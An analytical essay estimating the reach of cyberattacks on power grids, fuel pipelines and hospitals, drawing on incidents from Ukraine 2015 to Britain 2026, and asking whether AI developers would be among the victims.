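# How far AI-enabled cyberattacks on infrastructure would reach, and whether AI developers would be among the victims

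## The question, and how the reach of an attack is measured

A cyberattack on infrastructure disrupts electricity, fuel, water, hospital care or some other essential service by attacking the computers it depends on. Such attacks are older than today's AI, but the newer worry is AI uplift, the increase in what attackers can do because they use AI. In *The Big One* (February 2026), Axios asked seven former officials and security experts what a major AI-enabled attack would look like, and their answers differed widely on scale. Leon Panetta, a former US defense secretary, thought the tools would be powerful enough to "paralyze a country". Kevin Mandia, who founded the security firm Mandiant, expected a strike on a few targets or one industry, because he saw no sense in an attacker using its best weapons on everything at once. Both views are informed guesses, and neither man estimated how many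 people would be affected.

The number matters to the shared-fate argument, which holds that AI developers will avoid AI catastrophes because they would be victims themselves. If the catastrophe is human extinction, they obviously would be. "If everyone dies, they die too", a puzzled reader objects in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Sharing the danger would also give researchers a reason to correct problems as they come up. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, expected them to do so, and largely for that reason put a 90% chance on AI systems being safe without additional intervention, as Bergal (2019) reported in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*.

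The argument assumes that a catastrophe would hit the developers and that the prospect of being hit makes them careful. Critics have mostly disputed the second premise. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, notes that the heads of the leading AI companies continue their work even though they have spoken openly of a risk to everyone's lives, including their own. He suggests several reasons: a belief that someone else will build the technology anyway, a belief that one's own company would build it most safely, a "we can handle it" culture, and ordinary commercial pressure. The website essay adds that inventors have often died from their own work, including the Austrian rocket pioneer Max Valier, who was killed by an experimental engine in 1930.

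The other premise to examine is that an attack on infrastructure would affect AI developers at all. Extinction affects everyone by definition, but a blackout covers a limited area, and people outside it may be unaffected. The answer therefore depends on an attack's reach: how many people it affects, over what area, in which sectors and for how long.

### From the power plant to the socket

Electricity is the place to start because all sixteen sectors that the US government counts as critical infrastructure rely on it, as Knake notes in *A Cyberattack on the U.S. Power Grid*, a 2017 memorandum for the Council on Foreign Relations.

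Power plants generate electricity at between 2,300 and 24,000 volts, according to *How Transmission Works*, a fact sheet from PJM, the company that coordinates power flows across much of the Midwest and mid-Atlantic. Transformers beside the plant then raise the voltage to reduce the energy lost as heat in the wires. At a higher voltage the same power needs less current, and the heat loss grows with the square of the current, so doubling the voltage cuts the loss in a given wire to a quarter. High-voltage transmission lines carry the power over long distances to substations, which lower the voltage again. The distribution system, the poles and cables along ordinary streets, then carries it to homes and businesses. A few heavy users, such as large factories, buy directly from the transmission system.

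How many people a failure affects depends heavily on where along this path it happens. A broken distribution line may cut power to a few streets, but when Hurricane Ida knocked out all eight transmission lines feeding New Orleans in August 2021, the whole city lost grid power (Jiang and Li, 2026, *The U.S. power grid isn’t one big machine*). The upper levels also have more spare routes, however. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *U.S. electric system is made up of interconnections and balancing authorities* (2016) counts more than 7,300 power plants and nearly 160,000 miles of high-voltage line, with enough alternative paths that losing one line or plant need not interrupt anyone's service. A house at the end of a street usually has only one line. This fits with the Congressional Research Service's *Electricity*, a briefing for the US Congress updated in August 2026, which reports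 that most outages occur in distribution.

### Why the contiguous United States has three grids

An interconnection is a large area whose power plants are synchronized at one frequency, so a disturbance in one part shows up throughout. In the United States the frequency is 60 cycles per second. Operators hold it steady by matching supply to demand from moment to moment, and a mismatch can cause blackouts. The contiguous states have three interconnections: the Eastern, which covers roughly everything east of the Rocky Mountains; the Western, which runs from the Rockies to the Pacific; and a third that covers most of Texas. The Eastern and Western systems extend into Canada, and the Western also reaches a corner of Mexico.

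Nobody planned the grid's division into East, West and Texas. In the early twentieth century, neighboring power companies linked their lines so that they could help each other through outages and use the cheapest power plants first. In 1935 Congress placed wholesale power sales between states under federal regulation, and some companies in Texas found it simpler to trade only within the state. A Connecticut utility cut nearly all of its out-of-state connections for the same reason, while several Texas companies kept theirs, so *Connecting Past and Future* (Cohn 2022) finds the Texas separation more ordinary than the usual story of Texan defiance. The division between East and West has a separate history. *When the Grid Was the Grid* reports that a single synchronized system joined the vast majority of North America's power users from 1967 to 1975, but it proved difficult to operate.

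The three systems can still trade a little power, but only through "back-to-back" stations, most of them decades old and limited in capacity, according to Levine and Zhang's *Boosting reliability*. Each station converts one grid's alternating current to direct current, then back to alternating current in step with the other grid. Operators schedule how much power crosses, and the two grids never have to run in step, so a swing in frequency on one side does not automatically spread to the other. The electrical border is also a legal one, because regulators have treated Texas utilities that use such links as remaining outside interstate commerce, according to the Niskanen Center's *How HVDC transmission can keep Texas independent and resilient*.

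This border matters most for estimating reach because it keeps out both trouble and help. During the winter storm of February 2021, more than 4.5 million Texans lost power. Texas was linked to neighboring grids only by a handful of converter stations, and Jiang and Li report that it could import only enough power to cover about 6% of demand. California shares an interconnection with its neighbors. On the evening of its record demand of 52,061 megawatts in September 2022, it imported about 8,000 megawatts from neighboring areas and kept the power on.

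### The computers that run the equipment

A utility's office computers handle email, billing and records. Its operational technology is the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. The main device is the programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that operates equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. For example, a PLC at a water tower reads a level sensor, compares the reading with a set value, and starts the pump if the water is too low. It repeats this cycle for years.

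Operational technology differs from office technology in how it is run and designed, as well as in what it does. The National Academies' *Creating a More Secure and Resilient Power System*, a chapter by a committee that advises the US government on science, stresses that grid control systems run around the clock and that even a short interruption can have serious consequences. An office can take a server down on a Sunday to update it, but a control room has no quiet day for this. The older equipment also comes from a period when engineers assumed that everyone on the network was trustworthy, so devices would act on any properly formatted command, and security meant keeping outsiders off the network. From the early 2000s, utilities connected these systems to cheap internet-based technology because it made them more efficient.

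Knake points out that many control systems run on general-purpose computers a generation old, which their owners cannot update. This is ironic because a controller does one job and talks to a few other devices in a routine pattern, so an intruder ought to be easy to spot.

The distinction matters for reach because the number of computers or companies that attackers have entered is a poor guide to how many people lose a service. Stealing the billing records of ten million households harms those households but does not cut off their electricity. A wrong setting in one pumping station can leave a town without water. The distinction is not absolute, because an operator who can no longer schedule or track deliveries may stop a physical service even though every pump still works.

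### How an attack gets from a machine to the public

The simplest way an attack can affect people is by cutting off a local service. Attackers disable equipment, and the loss is limited to what that equipment supplied. According to the Congressional Research Service, two physical attacks in December 2022, in North Carolina and Washington State, cut power to tens of thousands of customers this way, but no cyberattack has yet caused an outage in the United States.

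Damage spreads further in a cascading failure, where the loss of some parts overloads or disconnects others. A cascade follows physical connections, so on the grid it can spread through an interconnection but cannot easily spread beyond it. Protective equipment also disconnects sections to save the rest, and operators do the same by hand. Most of the Texans who lost power in 2021 lost it because operators cut them off to prevent a total collapse. Failures can also spread between services, since water pumps need electricity. Hospitals across Texas ran short of power and water in the same week.

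In a common-cause failure, many sites fail together because they share the same software, device or supplier, even if nothing physically connects them. The same model of controller can be installed at waterworks in Texas and Ireland, and a flaw in it is present in both. The reach is limited by how widely customers have adopted the product and how similarly they have set it up, not by state lines, mountain ranges or converter stations.

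On the American grid, those two things have opposite effects on an attack's reach. The National Academies describe an industry that depends on a relatively small group of key vendors, which suggests that one flaw could give an attacker access to many utilities. The same chapter finds that utilities have very little in common in how they arrange their computers and communications, because each built for its own needs. An attacker who gets into fifty utilities through one product may therefore have to work out fifty different systems. It is hard to say how much protection this variety gives, and AI might weaken it if it makes unfamiliar systems easy to work out.

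### People, hours and meters

Reports of outages usually give a headcount or a duration, and either can mislead. Take two invented cases. In the first, a city of 200,000 people loses power for 5 hours. In the second, a valley of 20,000 people loses it for 10 days. By headcount the city's outage is ten times larger. By duration the valley's is 48 times longer. Person-hours lost, the number of people without a service multiplied by the hours they were without it, puts the two on one scale:

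- City: 200,000 × 5 = 1,000,000 person-hours
- Valley: 20,000 × 240 = 4,800,000 person-hours

The valley lost almost five times as much, though the city would probably have made the bigger headline.

The multiplication works only if everyone gets the service back at the same time, which is rare. Suppose crews reconnect half the city after 2 hours and the rest after 5. The loss is then 100,000 × 2 plus 100,000 × 5, or 700,000 person-hours. Multiplying the largest headcount by the longest wait always gives the highest possible answer, and published figures often lead readers to do this. Knake, for example, writes that the blackout of August 2003 left fifty million people without power for four days, which comes to 4.8 billion person-hours. Only some areas were without power that long, so the true figure is lower, but working out how much lower requires knowing how quickly power was restored.

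Utilities count customers. A customer is an account with a meter, which may belong to a person living alone, a family of six, a hospital or an apartment block. The Energy Information Administration counted 145 million customers in 2016, when the United States had about 323 million people, or a little over two people per customer. At that ratio, the roughly 5 million customers who lost power in Hurricane Helene in 2024 would be about 11 million people. This conversion is rough because many customers are businesses and the mix varies from place to place. Where a source counts only meters, the accurate unit is customer-hours.

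The System Average Interruption Duration Index, a standard industry measure, uses the same arithmetic. It divides the customer-hours lost in a year by the number of customers served. If the invented figures counted customers instead of people, and the utility served one million customers, the city outage would add 1 hour to its index and the valley outage 4.8 hours. The index is useful to a regulator, but it doesn't show that 98% of the utility's customers kept their power during the valley outage.

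A total in person-hours also hides how long each person went without power. The valley's 4.8 million person-hours could equally be 4.8 million people losing power for one hour each, which hardly anyone would mind for long. Over ten days, food spoils, medicines that need cooling go bad, and batteries and generator fuel run out. Because harm grows faster than the length of an outage, a total should be given alongside the number of people affected and the duration.

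### What it takes to be a victim

The phrase "they would be victims too" conflates whether an outage hits a person, how badly, and for how long. Two neighbors who lose power at the same minute can be affected very differently if one has a generator and a full tank and the other depends on an electric breathing machine. Knake observes that most rooftop solar systems feed the grid rather than the homes beneath them, so having panels may not protect a household. How long an outage lasts depends largely on whether anything is broken. After Hurricane Ida disabled 216 substations and more than 2,000 miles of transmission line, the hardest-hit areas waited weeks for power. An attack that only switches equipment off leaves it ready to switch on again, provided the operators can regain control.

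Showing that an attack would affect AI developers is not enough to support the shared-fate argument, because a one-hour power cut once in a career is unlikely to change how anyone builds AI.

The chance of being hit also matters. If the invented outages struck at random in a state of 40 million people, the city outage would affect one resident in 200 and the valley outage one in 2,000. The expected loss per resident would be a minute and a half for the city outage and about seven minutes for the valley outage. Real attacks are not random, and AI developers are not spread evenly across the population, so their odds could be much better or much worse than the average.

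## Cyberattacks on electricity supply, from Ukraine in 2015 to Britain in 2026

Hackers are known to have blacked out homes only a handful of times, all in Ukraine. In Poland and Britain, they damaged or stopped equipment at power sites without cutting off anyone's power. These cases are the most direct evidence of how far a cyberattack on electricity reaches.

### Ukraine, December 2015

On the afternoon of December 23, 2015, intruders took over the control systems of three regional power companies in Ukraine and opened breakers at more than fifty substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. The three attacks came within 30 minutes of each other, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. American investigators interviewed company staff but could not examine the technical evidence themselves.

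All three companies ran distribution networks, which deliver power to homes and businesses, so the attackers had to switch off many substations to reach even this many people. Kyivoblenergo lost 30 substations for three hours, according to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint study by a security training institute and the North American power industry's center for sharing warnings. Farther west, a Ukrainian news outlet reported that half of the Ivano-Frankivsk region had no electricity. Insurance Journal's *Hackers Caused Ukraine Outage with Malware & Remote Power Cut* (2016) reports that 80,000 customers of the company there, Prykarpattyaoblenergo, lost power for six hours. SANS and E-ISAC give the same figure of 80,000 for Kyivoblenergo, so the total is more certain than the number for each company.

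The attackers caused the blackout by opening breakers with the companies' own control software. Lee and Conway, two of the investigators, point out in *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack* that the software is designed to do this. The blackout was easy to undo because an open breaker still works and someone at the substation can close it. Staff had learned to run the network by hand during earlier equipment failures and lightning strikes.

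The attackers had tried to slow them down. They erased company computers, ruined the devices that connected substations to the control rooms, and set the servers' backup power to switch off. They also flooded one call center with thousands of calls so that customers could not report outages. Customers had power again within about six hours, but Lee and Conway say the companies went without automatic control for almost a year. An outage caused by a storm or a second attack in those months would probably have taken longer to fix.

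Ukrainian officials blamed Russia's security services almost immediately. The US government formally did so only years later, and CISA added the attribution to its alert in July 2021. SANS and E-ISAC did not address attribution. They rated the effect on the power system as low because the outage was short and reached a very small share of Ukraine's consumers, but said the three companies would probably rate it high or critical.

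### Kyiv, December 2016

A year later, on December 17, 2016, attackers hit a higher level of the grid, a transmission substation near Kyiv. The substation carried about 200 megawatts, roughly a fifth of the capital's consumption, and the outage lasted about an hour, according to OT Security Notes (2026), a set of lecture notes.

This time malicious software did the switching. Lee and Conway say that a job that took 20 people 45 minutes in 2015 now took 45 seconds, and that the attackers could have used the software at any transmission substation in the world with the same equipment. Lee runs Dragos, which sells protection against such attacks. The actual result was much more modest, and *Anatomy of an attack* (2019), a conference paper on the software, calls its direct effects "rather unimpressive" given what it might have done.

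The attackers may have wanted an outage much longer than an hour. SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage* describes a later analysis by Joe Slowik, then a researcher at Dragos. He studied a part of the software that targeted protective relays, which disconnect equipment when the current through it becomes dangerous. Slowik concluded that the attackers meant to disable the relays before operators switched the power back on, so that a surge could damage the transmission equipment. Restoring power quickly, which had limited the 2015 outage, would then have caused damage that might have taken months to repair.

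The plan failed. The tool contained errors and did not disable the relays, and the attackers, who had targeted hundreds of control systems, got into fewer than they intended. Slowik inferred their aim from the code and the order of events, which is reasonable but not conclusive evidence. He also cautioned that other safeguards might have protected the equipment even if the relays had failed.

The 2016 attack has been officially attributed to Russia too. In October 2020 the US Justice Department charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, in a case that covers both Ukrainian blackouts. Security researchers call the officers' unit Sandworm.

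### Ukraine in wartime, 2022

In April 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukrainian officials announced that they had stopped an attack on high-voltage substations. The attackers had a new version of the 2016 software. A deputy energy minister said that two million people could have lost power, but nobody outside the government has been able to check that figure.

A second attack succeeded on October 10, 2022. The security firm Mandiant reported a year later that Sandworm had opened breakers at a Ukrainian substation on the same day that Russian missiles were striking the country's infrastructure. Mandiant did not publish the substation's location, the number of customers affected or the length of the outage, so the attack's reach is unknown. In *Thrice Is Nice*, a slide presentation reviewing the Ukrainian cases, Slowik calls the attackers' record against the country's electricity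 supply "mixed".

### Poland, December 2025

On December 29, 2025, during low temperatures and snowstorms, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and two combined heat and power plants, which make electricity and pipe the leftover heat to nearby buildings. No customer lost electricity or heat.

The attackers disabled the controllers that regional grid companies use to monitor and control the wind and solar farms, but the farms kept generating electricity. According to the US government's alert, quoted by CyberScoop, the grid operator "could not control or monitor them by their intended design". The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, compares the attack to arson.

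Sources disagree about how close this came to a blackout. ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites*, a summary of findings by Dragos, puts the farms' capacity at about 1.2 gigawatts, or roughly 5% of Poland's total, and warns that attacks of this kind can severely disturb a grid's frequency. CERT Polska agrees that the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation, but reports that losing all 30 farms together would not have destabilized the Polish system at the time. CERT Polska's assessment deserves more weight because it concerns the conditions on that day. Poland also shares an interconnected grid with most of continental Europe, so power plants in other countries would have helped to keep the frequency stable.

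The larger heat and power plant supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Intruders had been in its network for months, possibly since March, and on December 29 they tried to erase the data on its computers, but the plant's security software blocked them. A senior Polish minister said the attacks had come "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. The British government later said that 500,000 citizens could have lost electricity. However, CERT Polska's report gives half a million as the number of customers who receive heat. It describes an attempt to destroy data but does not establish that the boilers would have stopped.

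At a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, the attackers did shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system at around 7 a.m. Half an hour later, while the intruders were still active in the network, staff began resetting the controllers and restoring their programs from backups. The interruption was short and customers noticed nothing, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*.

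The attackers had reached this plant from a wind farm, through a private mobile network that both sites used to communicate with the grid company. The sites had no other connection. An attack can therefore spread between sites through communication links that maps of power lines don't show, although this one spread to only one plant.

AI had a small part in the attack. CERT Polska judges that a language model probably wrote most of the program that destroyed files at the manufacturing company. The program's method of destroying files looks designed for speed, but is slower than overwriting each file from beginning to end.

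Investigators disagreed about who was responsible. CERT Polska traced the attackers' servers and routers to Static Tundra, a group that analysts associate with Center 16 of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The security firms ESET and Dragos had pointed with moderate confidence to a different group (The Hacker News, 2026). In July 2026, the European Union's *Cyber / Russia*, a statement on behalf of all member states, blamed the FSB center for sabotage in Poland. *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*, from the British foreign ministry (FCDO), did the same.

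### A British power plant, July 2026

Much less is public about the British case. On August 22, 2026, The Telegraph reported that hackers linked to Iran had forced a power plant offline for four days in July. The energy minister Michael Shanks confirmed that a cyber incident had affected a "small-scale energy generator" but did not name it, according to Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*. The length of the outage and the link to Iran come from the newspaper's sources, and ministers did not publicly blame anyone when they confirmed the incident. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* reports that the type of plant and the devices involved are still unknown. One security executive told Axios with medium confidence that the same attackers were behind that summer's attacks on American water utilities.

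Nobody lost power because the plant was small and other power plants covered the shortfall. Ynetnews' *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days in unprecedented cyberattack* quotes a government source who called the plant "less than a rounding error compared to grid capacity" and said it was far below the size at which generators must report such incidents.

### How much service people lost

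In the 2015 attack, 225,000 customers were without power for roughly three to six hours each, a total of roughly 675,000 to 1.35 million customer-hours. No customer count has been published for the 2016 attack, which cut a fifth of Kyiv's load for an hour. Kyiv had about three million people, so if a fifth of them lost power, the total was about 600,000 person-hours. This is a rough guess, because factories and offices also use power.

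| Attack | Who lost power, and for how long | Service lost | What limited the damage | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | 225,000 customers of three regional companies, up to about 6 hours | 0.7 to 1.35 million customer-hours | Staff ran the network by hand | Official: Russia |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | About a fifth of Kyiv's load, about 1 hour | Roughly 600,000 person-hours | Errors in the attackers' software | Official: Russia (GRU) |
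| Ukraine, April 2022 | No outage, by the official account | None | Defenders found the attack in time | Official: Russia |
| Ukraine, October 2022 | Unpublished | Unknown | Unknown | Security firm: Sandworm |
| Poland, December 2025 | Nobody | None | Security software, saved programs, ample other generation | Official: Russia (FSB) |
| Britain, July 2026 | Nobody; plant offline 4 days | None | Small plant, other generation | Press: Iran |

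Even the largest loss in the table, 1.35 million customer-hours, is small compared with the losses bad weather can cause. Hurricane Helene cut power to roughly 5 million customers. If they had all been out at once, they would have lost that many customer-hours in about 16 minutes.

The known blackouts caused by cyberattacks all came from attacks on the network that delivers electricity. When attackers open a breaker, the customers behind it have no power until somebody closes it. The attacks on power plants and wind farms cut off nobody, because a grid routinely replaces missing generation from elsewhere. It could not do so if attackers stopped enough generation at once. Still, the number of power plants hacked, or even forced offline, is a poor measure of reach.

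### Could the attackers have done more?

The outages may have been small because the attackers lacked the skill to cause larger ones, in which case better AI tools could make the next blackout larger. The attackers may instead have chosen to hold back. The size of the next blackout would then depend more on their motives, which a war could quickly change.

The main evidence that attackers have held back comes from the 2015 attack in Ukraine. CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, an entry in a legal reference work by a NATO-accredited research center, judges that the hackers most likely meant the attack as a test. They controlled breakers in three companies and switched off a small part of the country for an evening. The 2016 software could work with types of equipment that its target did not use, which suggests that its makers had other targets in mind and left them alone.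 In Poland, the attackers could have interrupted generation at the wind farms but did not. The Telegraph thought the British attack might have been a show of capability and was unlikely to have been aimed at seriously harming civilians.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The hackers in 2015 wrecked their victim's means of recovery, which they did not need to do if they only wanted to send a message, though they may also have been testing whether they could do it. A small British generator is a strange choice for a show of strength if Iran could have stopped a large one. The attackers may have chosen it simply because they could get into it.

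Failure explains the 2016 attack better than restraint does. If Slowik is right, the attackers wanted an outage of months and got an hour because their software did not work. At the large Polish plant, security software stopped the attack. At the smaller one, the attackers there failed to get past the firewall, and they could not connect to some of the equipment because they had looked for it in the wrong place. Restraint is hardest to reconcile with the war in Ukraine. A government firing missiles at power stations had little reason to spare them from hackers, yet the only successful cyberattack on electricity known from 2022 struck a single substation. Missiles may have made hacking less necessary, but the attackers evidently still thought it worth trying.

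On balance, inability explains more of the record, at least for Russia. But that inability has several causes, and AI would help attackers more with some than with others. Experts told Axios that AI reduces the time and expertise attackers need to understand specialized equipment. It could plausibly have caught the coding errors of 2016 or the failed connections in Poland. It would do much less to stop engineers from restoring power by hand at a substation, or to overcome the spare generation on a large grid. To cause a longer blackout, an attacker would have to damage equipment that takes months to replace, and Slowik's caution about other safeguards also applies to that kind of attack.

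### The attacks nobody counts

This record includes only attacks that someone recognized and made public. The attack on the smaller Polish plant almost went unrecognized. Contractors were doing maintenance there, so the operators blamed the shutdown on a contractor's mistake and reported it for information only. CERT Polska looked further because other energy sites had been attacked on the same day. Its investigation took more than three months and, according to The Record, succeeded only because one router had kept its activity log through a factory reset. The Hacker News (2026) notes that the Polish prime minister had mentioned two plants in January, so the government at least suspected the second attack months before CERT Polska published the details in August.

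Other cases have probably gone unrecognized. Lee and Conway say that some organizations cannot tell whether a cyberattack caused an incident, because they kept no record of the commands passing between their machines. The British plant was below the legal threshold for reporting, and the public learned about the attack from a newspaper the following month.

The missing attacks are probably small ones, because a brief fault at a minor plant is easy to blame on a contractor, while investigators will look into a blackout affecting millions. A fuller list would therefore add mostly attacks with little or no effect on the public, making the typical attack look even smaller. Intruders who have gained access but not yet used it are harder to assess, since they have caused none of the hours lost so far but may cause some later.

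Six known attacks are also too few to rule out a large one. If 39% of the attacks that determined hackers might carry out would cut off at least a million customers, a random sample of six would still include none that large about one time in twenty (0.61^6 ≈ 0.05). The six known attacks are not a random sample, because Russian hackers account for at least five of them, and four were against one country whose engineers were used to working by hand.

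## Ransomware against the Colonial Pipeline and hospitals

Most hackers known to have attacked electricity supplies worked for governments. Criminals seeking money have disrupted services for more people, mainly with ransomware, malicious software that locks or steals data so the attacker can demand payment. They usually lock office computers, not the machinery, but a pipeline or hospital may still stop working normally because its staff no longer know which systems are safe or cannot see the information they need.

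### Why Colonial shut its own pipeline

On May 7, 2021, the Colonial Pipeline Company, which runs the largest fuel pipeline in the United States, found that a criminal group called DarkSide had locked some of its office computers. *Colonial Pipeline Hack Highlights Growing Energy Security Risks* (Pyziur and Pugliaresi, 2021) reports that the attackers hit a billing and customer communication system. The pumps and valves still worked, but the company disconnected the operational technology that controls the pipeline so that the intruders could not move into it, and it could not run the pipeline without those controls. This account comes from *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2022), the record of a hearing at which senators questioned Colonial's chief executive, Joseph Blount.

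Blount paid a ransom of $4.4 million for a key to unlock the computers. Unlocking the data was slow, and Colonial also had to check the rest of its systems, so the pipeline did not begin to restart until May 12. According to the Department of Energy, the whole system was running and delivering to all markets by May 13, six days after the shutdown.

The attackers may never have been able to reach the pipeline's controls, but Colonial could not know that on the first day. How long such an outage lasts depends partly on how quickly the victim can confirm that its controls have not been compromised. A company that keeps its office and control networks well separated, and can prove it, has less reason to shut down. An attacker can cause a shutdown like this one without knowing anything about pumps or valves.

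### How six days emptied the gas stations

The pipeline runs about 5,500 miles from Houston, Texas, to Linden, New Jersey, and can carry 2.5 million barrels of gasoline, diesel, heating oil and jet fuel a day. Blount told the Senate that this was nearly half the fuel used on the East Coast and that more than 50 million people relied on it.

The Southeast relied on the Colonial Pipeline more than the Northeast did. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Cyberattack halts fuel movement on Colonial petroleum pipeline* (2021) explains that no refinery between Alabama and the mid-Atlantic produces much transport fuel, so the Southeast gets most of its supply by pipeline. Another pipeline, with less than a third of Colonial's capacity, runs from the Gulf Coast as far as Washington, D.C., and ships can bring limited amounts to ports such as Savannah and Norfolk. The Northeast has its own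 refineries and can import fuel from Europe and Canada.

The federal government relaxed driving limits for fuel truckers in 17 states and Washington, D.C., which roughly indicates the area affected. Serious shortages covered a smaller area. Early in the shutdown, 12% of stations in North Carolina and 8.6% in Virginia had no gasoline, according to McGraw Hill's *Gasoline Pipeline Hack Causes Fuel Shortage on East Coast* (2021). At the peak, more than 16,000 stations were empty. According to Pyziur and Pugliaresi, many stations, and possibly most, ran out of gasoline in Georgia, the Carolinas and Washington, D.C. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie describes stations running out from Florida to Maryland.

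Drivers made the shortage much worse by hoarding. Suppose the average car has a 15-gallon tank, half full, and burns 1.5 gallons a day. If every driver fills up on the same day, stations have to sell 7.5 gallons per car, which is five days' worth, even though nobody is driving any farther. A station that expected its next delivery on Thursday is empty by Monday night because its fuel is now in drivers' tanks.

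The official storage figures also suggest that distribution was a bigger problem than the total fuel supply. The six-day shutdown left at most 15 million barrels of fuel of all kinds undelivered. A week before the attack, the Lower Atlantic region, roughly Virginia to Florida, had 23.8 million barrels of gasoline alone in storage. The comparison is loose, because that stock was 9% below the five-year average and some of it has to stay in the tanks to keep them working. But Akshaya Jha, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, also told Fortune (2021) at the time that the difficulty was moving the fuel, because there were too few truck drivers.

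The shortage continued after the pipeline reopened because fuel moves through it at 3 to 5 miles per hour. Gasoline that enters at Houston takes about two and a half weeks to reach New York Harbor. The Energy Information Administration warned that some places might have to rely on stored fuel for several days after the restart.

The person-hours lost are impossible to estimate sensibly, because most of the 50 million people who relied on the pipeline still had fuel in the tank or found some at the next station. The published figures are for empty stations, not for drivers who had to cancel a trip or miss work.

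### Prices, and the West Coast

On May 12 the average U.S. gasoline price passed $3 a gallon for the first time since 2014. The Week's *U.S. gas prices rise above $3 a gallon amid pipeline ransomware attack* named the shutdown as the immediate cause. Senator Rob Portman told the hearing that prices had "skyrocketed".

The measured effect on gasoline prices was much smaller. University of Kansas' *Cyberattack on Colonial Pipeline affected gas prices far less than initially reported* (2021) describes a study by the economist Tsvetan Tsvetanov and the doctoral student Srishti Slaria. They used a method called difference-in-differences to compare changes in daily gasoline prices in affected cities with changes in other cities over the same period. If gasoline had risen by 12 cents in a city on the pipeline and 5 cents in a city off it, the method would put the shutdown's effect at 7 cents.

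Tsvetanov and Slaria found an average increase of 4 cents a gallon, or 60 cents on a 15-gallon tank. Prices barely rose until the end of the six days, and the increase persisted after the pipeline reopened. Demand was already pushing prices up as the pandemic eased, which probably explains much of the rest of the rise. The 4-cent average can hide steep increases at particular stations, and it doesn't include the value of the time drivers spent looking for fuel.

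There is no sign that the attack affected fuel supplies on the West Coast. Colonial's line starts in Texas and runs northeast. Pyziur and Pugliaresi count it among six large systems that carry fuel from the Gulf Coast and Midwest to the area between the Atlantic and the eastern slopes of the Rockies, so losing all six would not have cut off any pipeline to California. A small effect on prices there is harder to rule out, because difference-in-differences subtracts any increase that affected and unaffected cities share. At worst, drivers in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, might have paid slightly more per gallon.

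### How diverted ambulances spread the harm

A hospital computer outage is more dangerous than a fuel shortage because someone having a stroke needs treatment immediately, while a driver can usually put off a trip for a few days.

A hospital hit by ransomware normally stays open, but its staff may lose access to patient records, scans and laboratory results and have to work on paper. Nearly 75% of ransomware attacks on American hospitals between 2016 and 2021 affected patient care, according to *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack*. Hospitals commonly respond by asking ambulances to take emergency patients elsewhere. The patients then travel farther and arrive at a second hospital that did not plan for them. Its waiting room and beds fill up, and it may have to divert ambulances too. The American Hospital Association (2023) calls the affected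 area the "ransomware blast radius".

The best-documented case began on the evening of May 1, 2021, six days before Colonial's shutdown, when ransomware infected Scripps Health in San Diego. Scripps's four hospitals handled about a quarter of the region's inpatients, and the disruption lasted four weeks. In *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023) studied 19,857 visits to two emergency departments in a different hospital group that was not attacked. They compared the four weeks before the attack, the four weeks of disruption and the four weeks that followed.

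| Two unattacked emergency departments | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits per day (mean) | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Wait for a treatment room (median) | 21 min | 31 min | 23 min |
| Time in the department for patients later admitted (median) | 10 h 14 min | 13 h 42 min | 11 h 20 min |
| Confirmed strokes in four weeks | 22 | 47 | 28 |
| Ambulance diversion across the county, hours per day (median) | 27 | 47 | 31 |

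Ambulance arrivals at the two departments rose by 35%, and the number of patients who left before a clinician had seen them more than doubled. Diversion hours are the total time the county's hospitals spent turning ambulances away. Twenty-seven hours a day is roughly equivalent to closing one emergency department to ambulances around the clock, and 47 hours to closing two.

The hospitals seem to have protected their most urgent patients after they arrived. Patients with a suspected stroke had a brain scan a median of 18 minutes after arriving, compared with 19 before the attack, so the longer waits fell mainly on less urgent patients. But these figures leave out any extra time in the ambulance.

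The study's main weakness is the lack of a comparison group. Emergency visits stayed about 10% above their starting level in the four weeks after the attack, which suggests that something else was also raising them, perhaps the return of patients who had avoided hospitals during the pandemic. The evidence on strokes and ambulance arrivals is stronger because both fell back when the attacked hospitals recovered. Several of those hospitals were stroke centers, so their patients had to go elsewhere.

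Pham, Loo and colleagues (2024), in *Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes*, looked at cardiac arrests at the same two unattacked hospitals over the same weeks. There were 21 before the attack, 38 during it and 19 afterward. Among people whose hearts had stopped outside the hospital, 4 of 10 (40%) survived with good brain function before the attack, compared with 1 of 22 (4.5%) during it. These numbers are so small that two more good recoveries would have tripled the rate during the attack. Pham and colleagues also lacked complete records of how long the ambulances took, so they could not test whether diversion caused the deaths.

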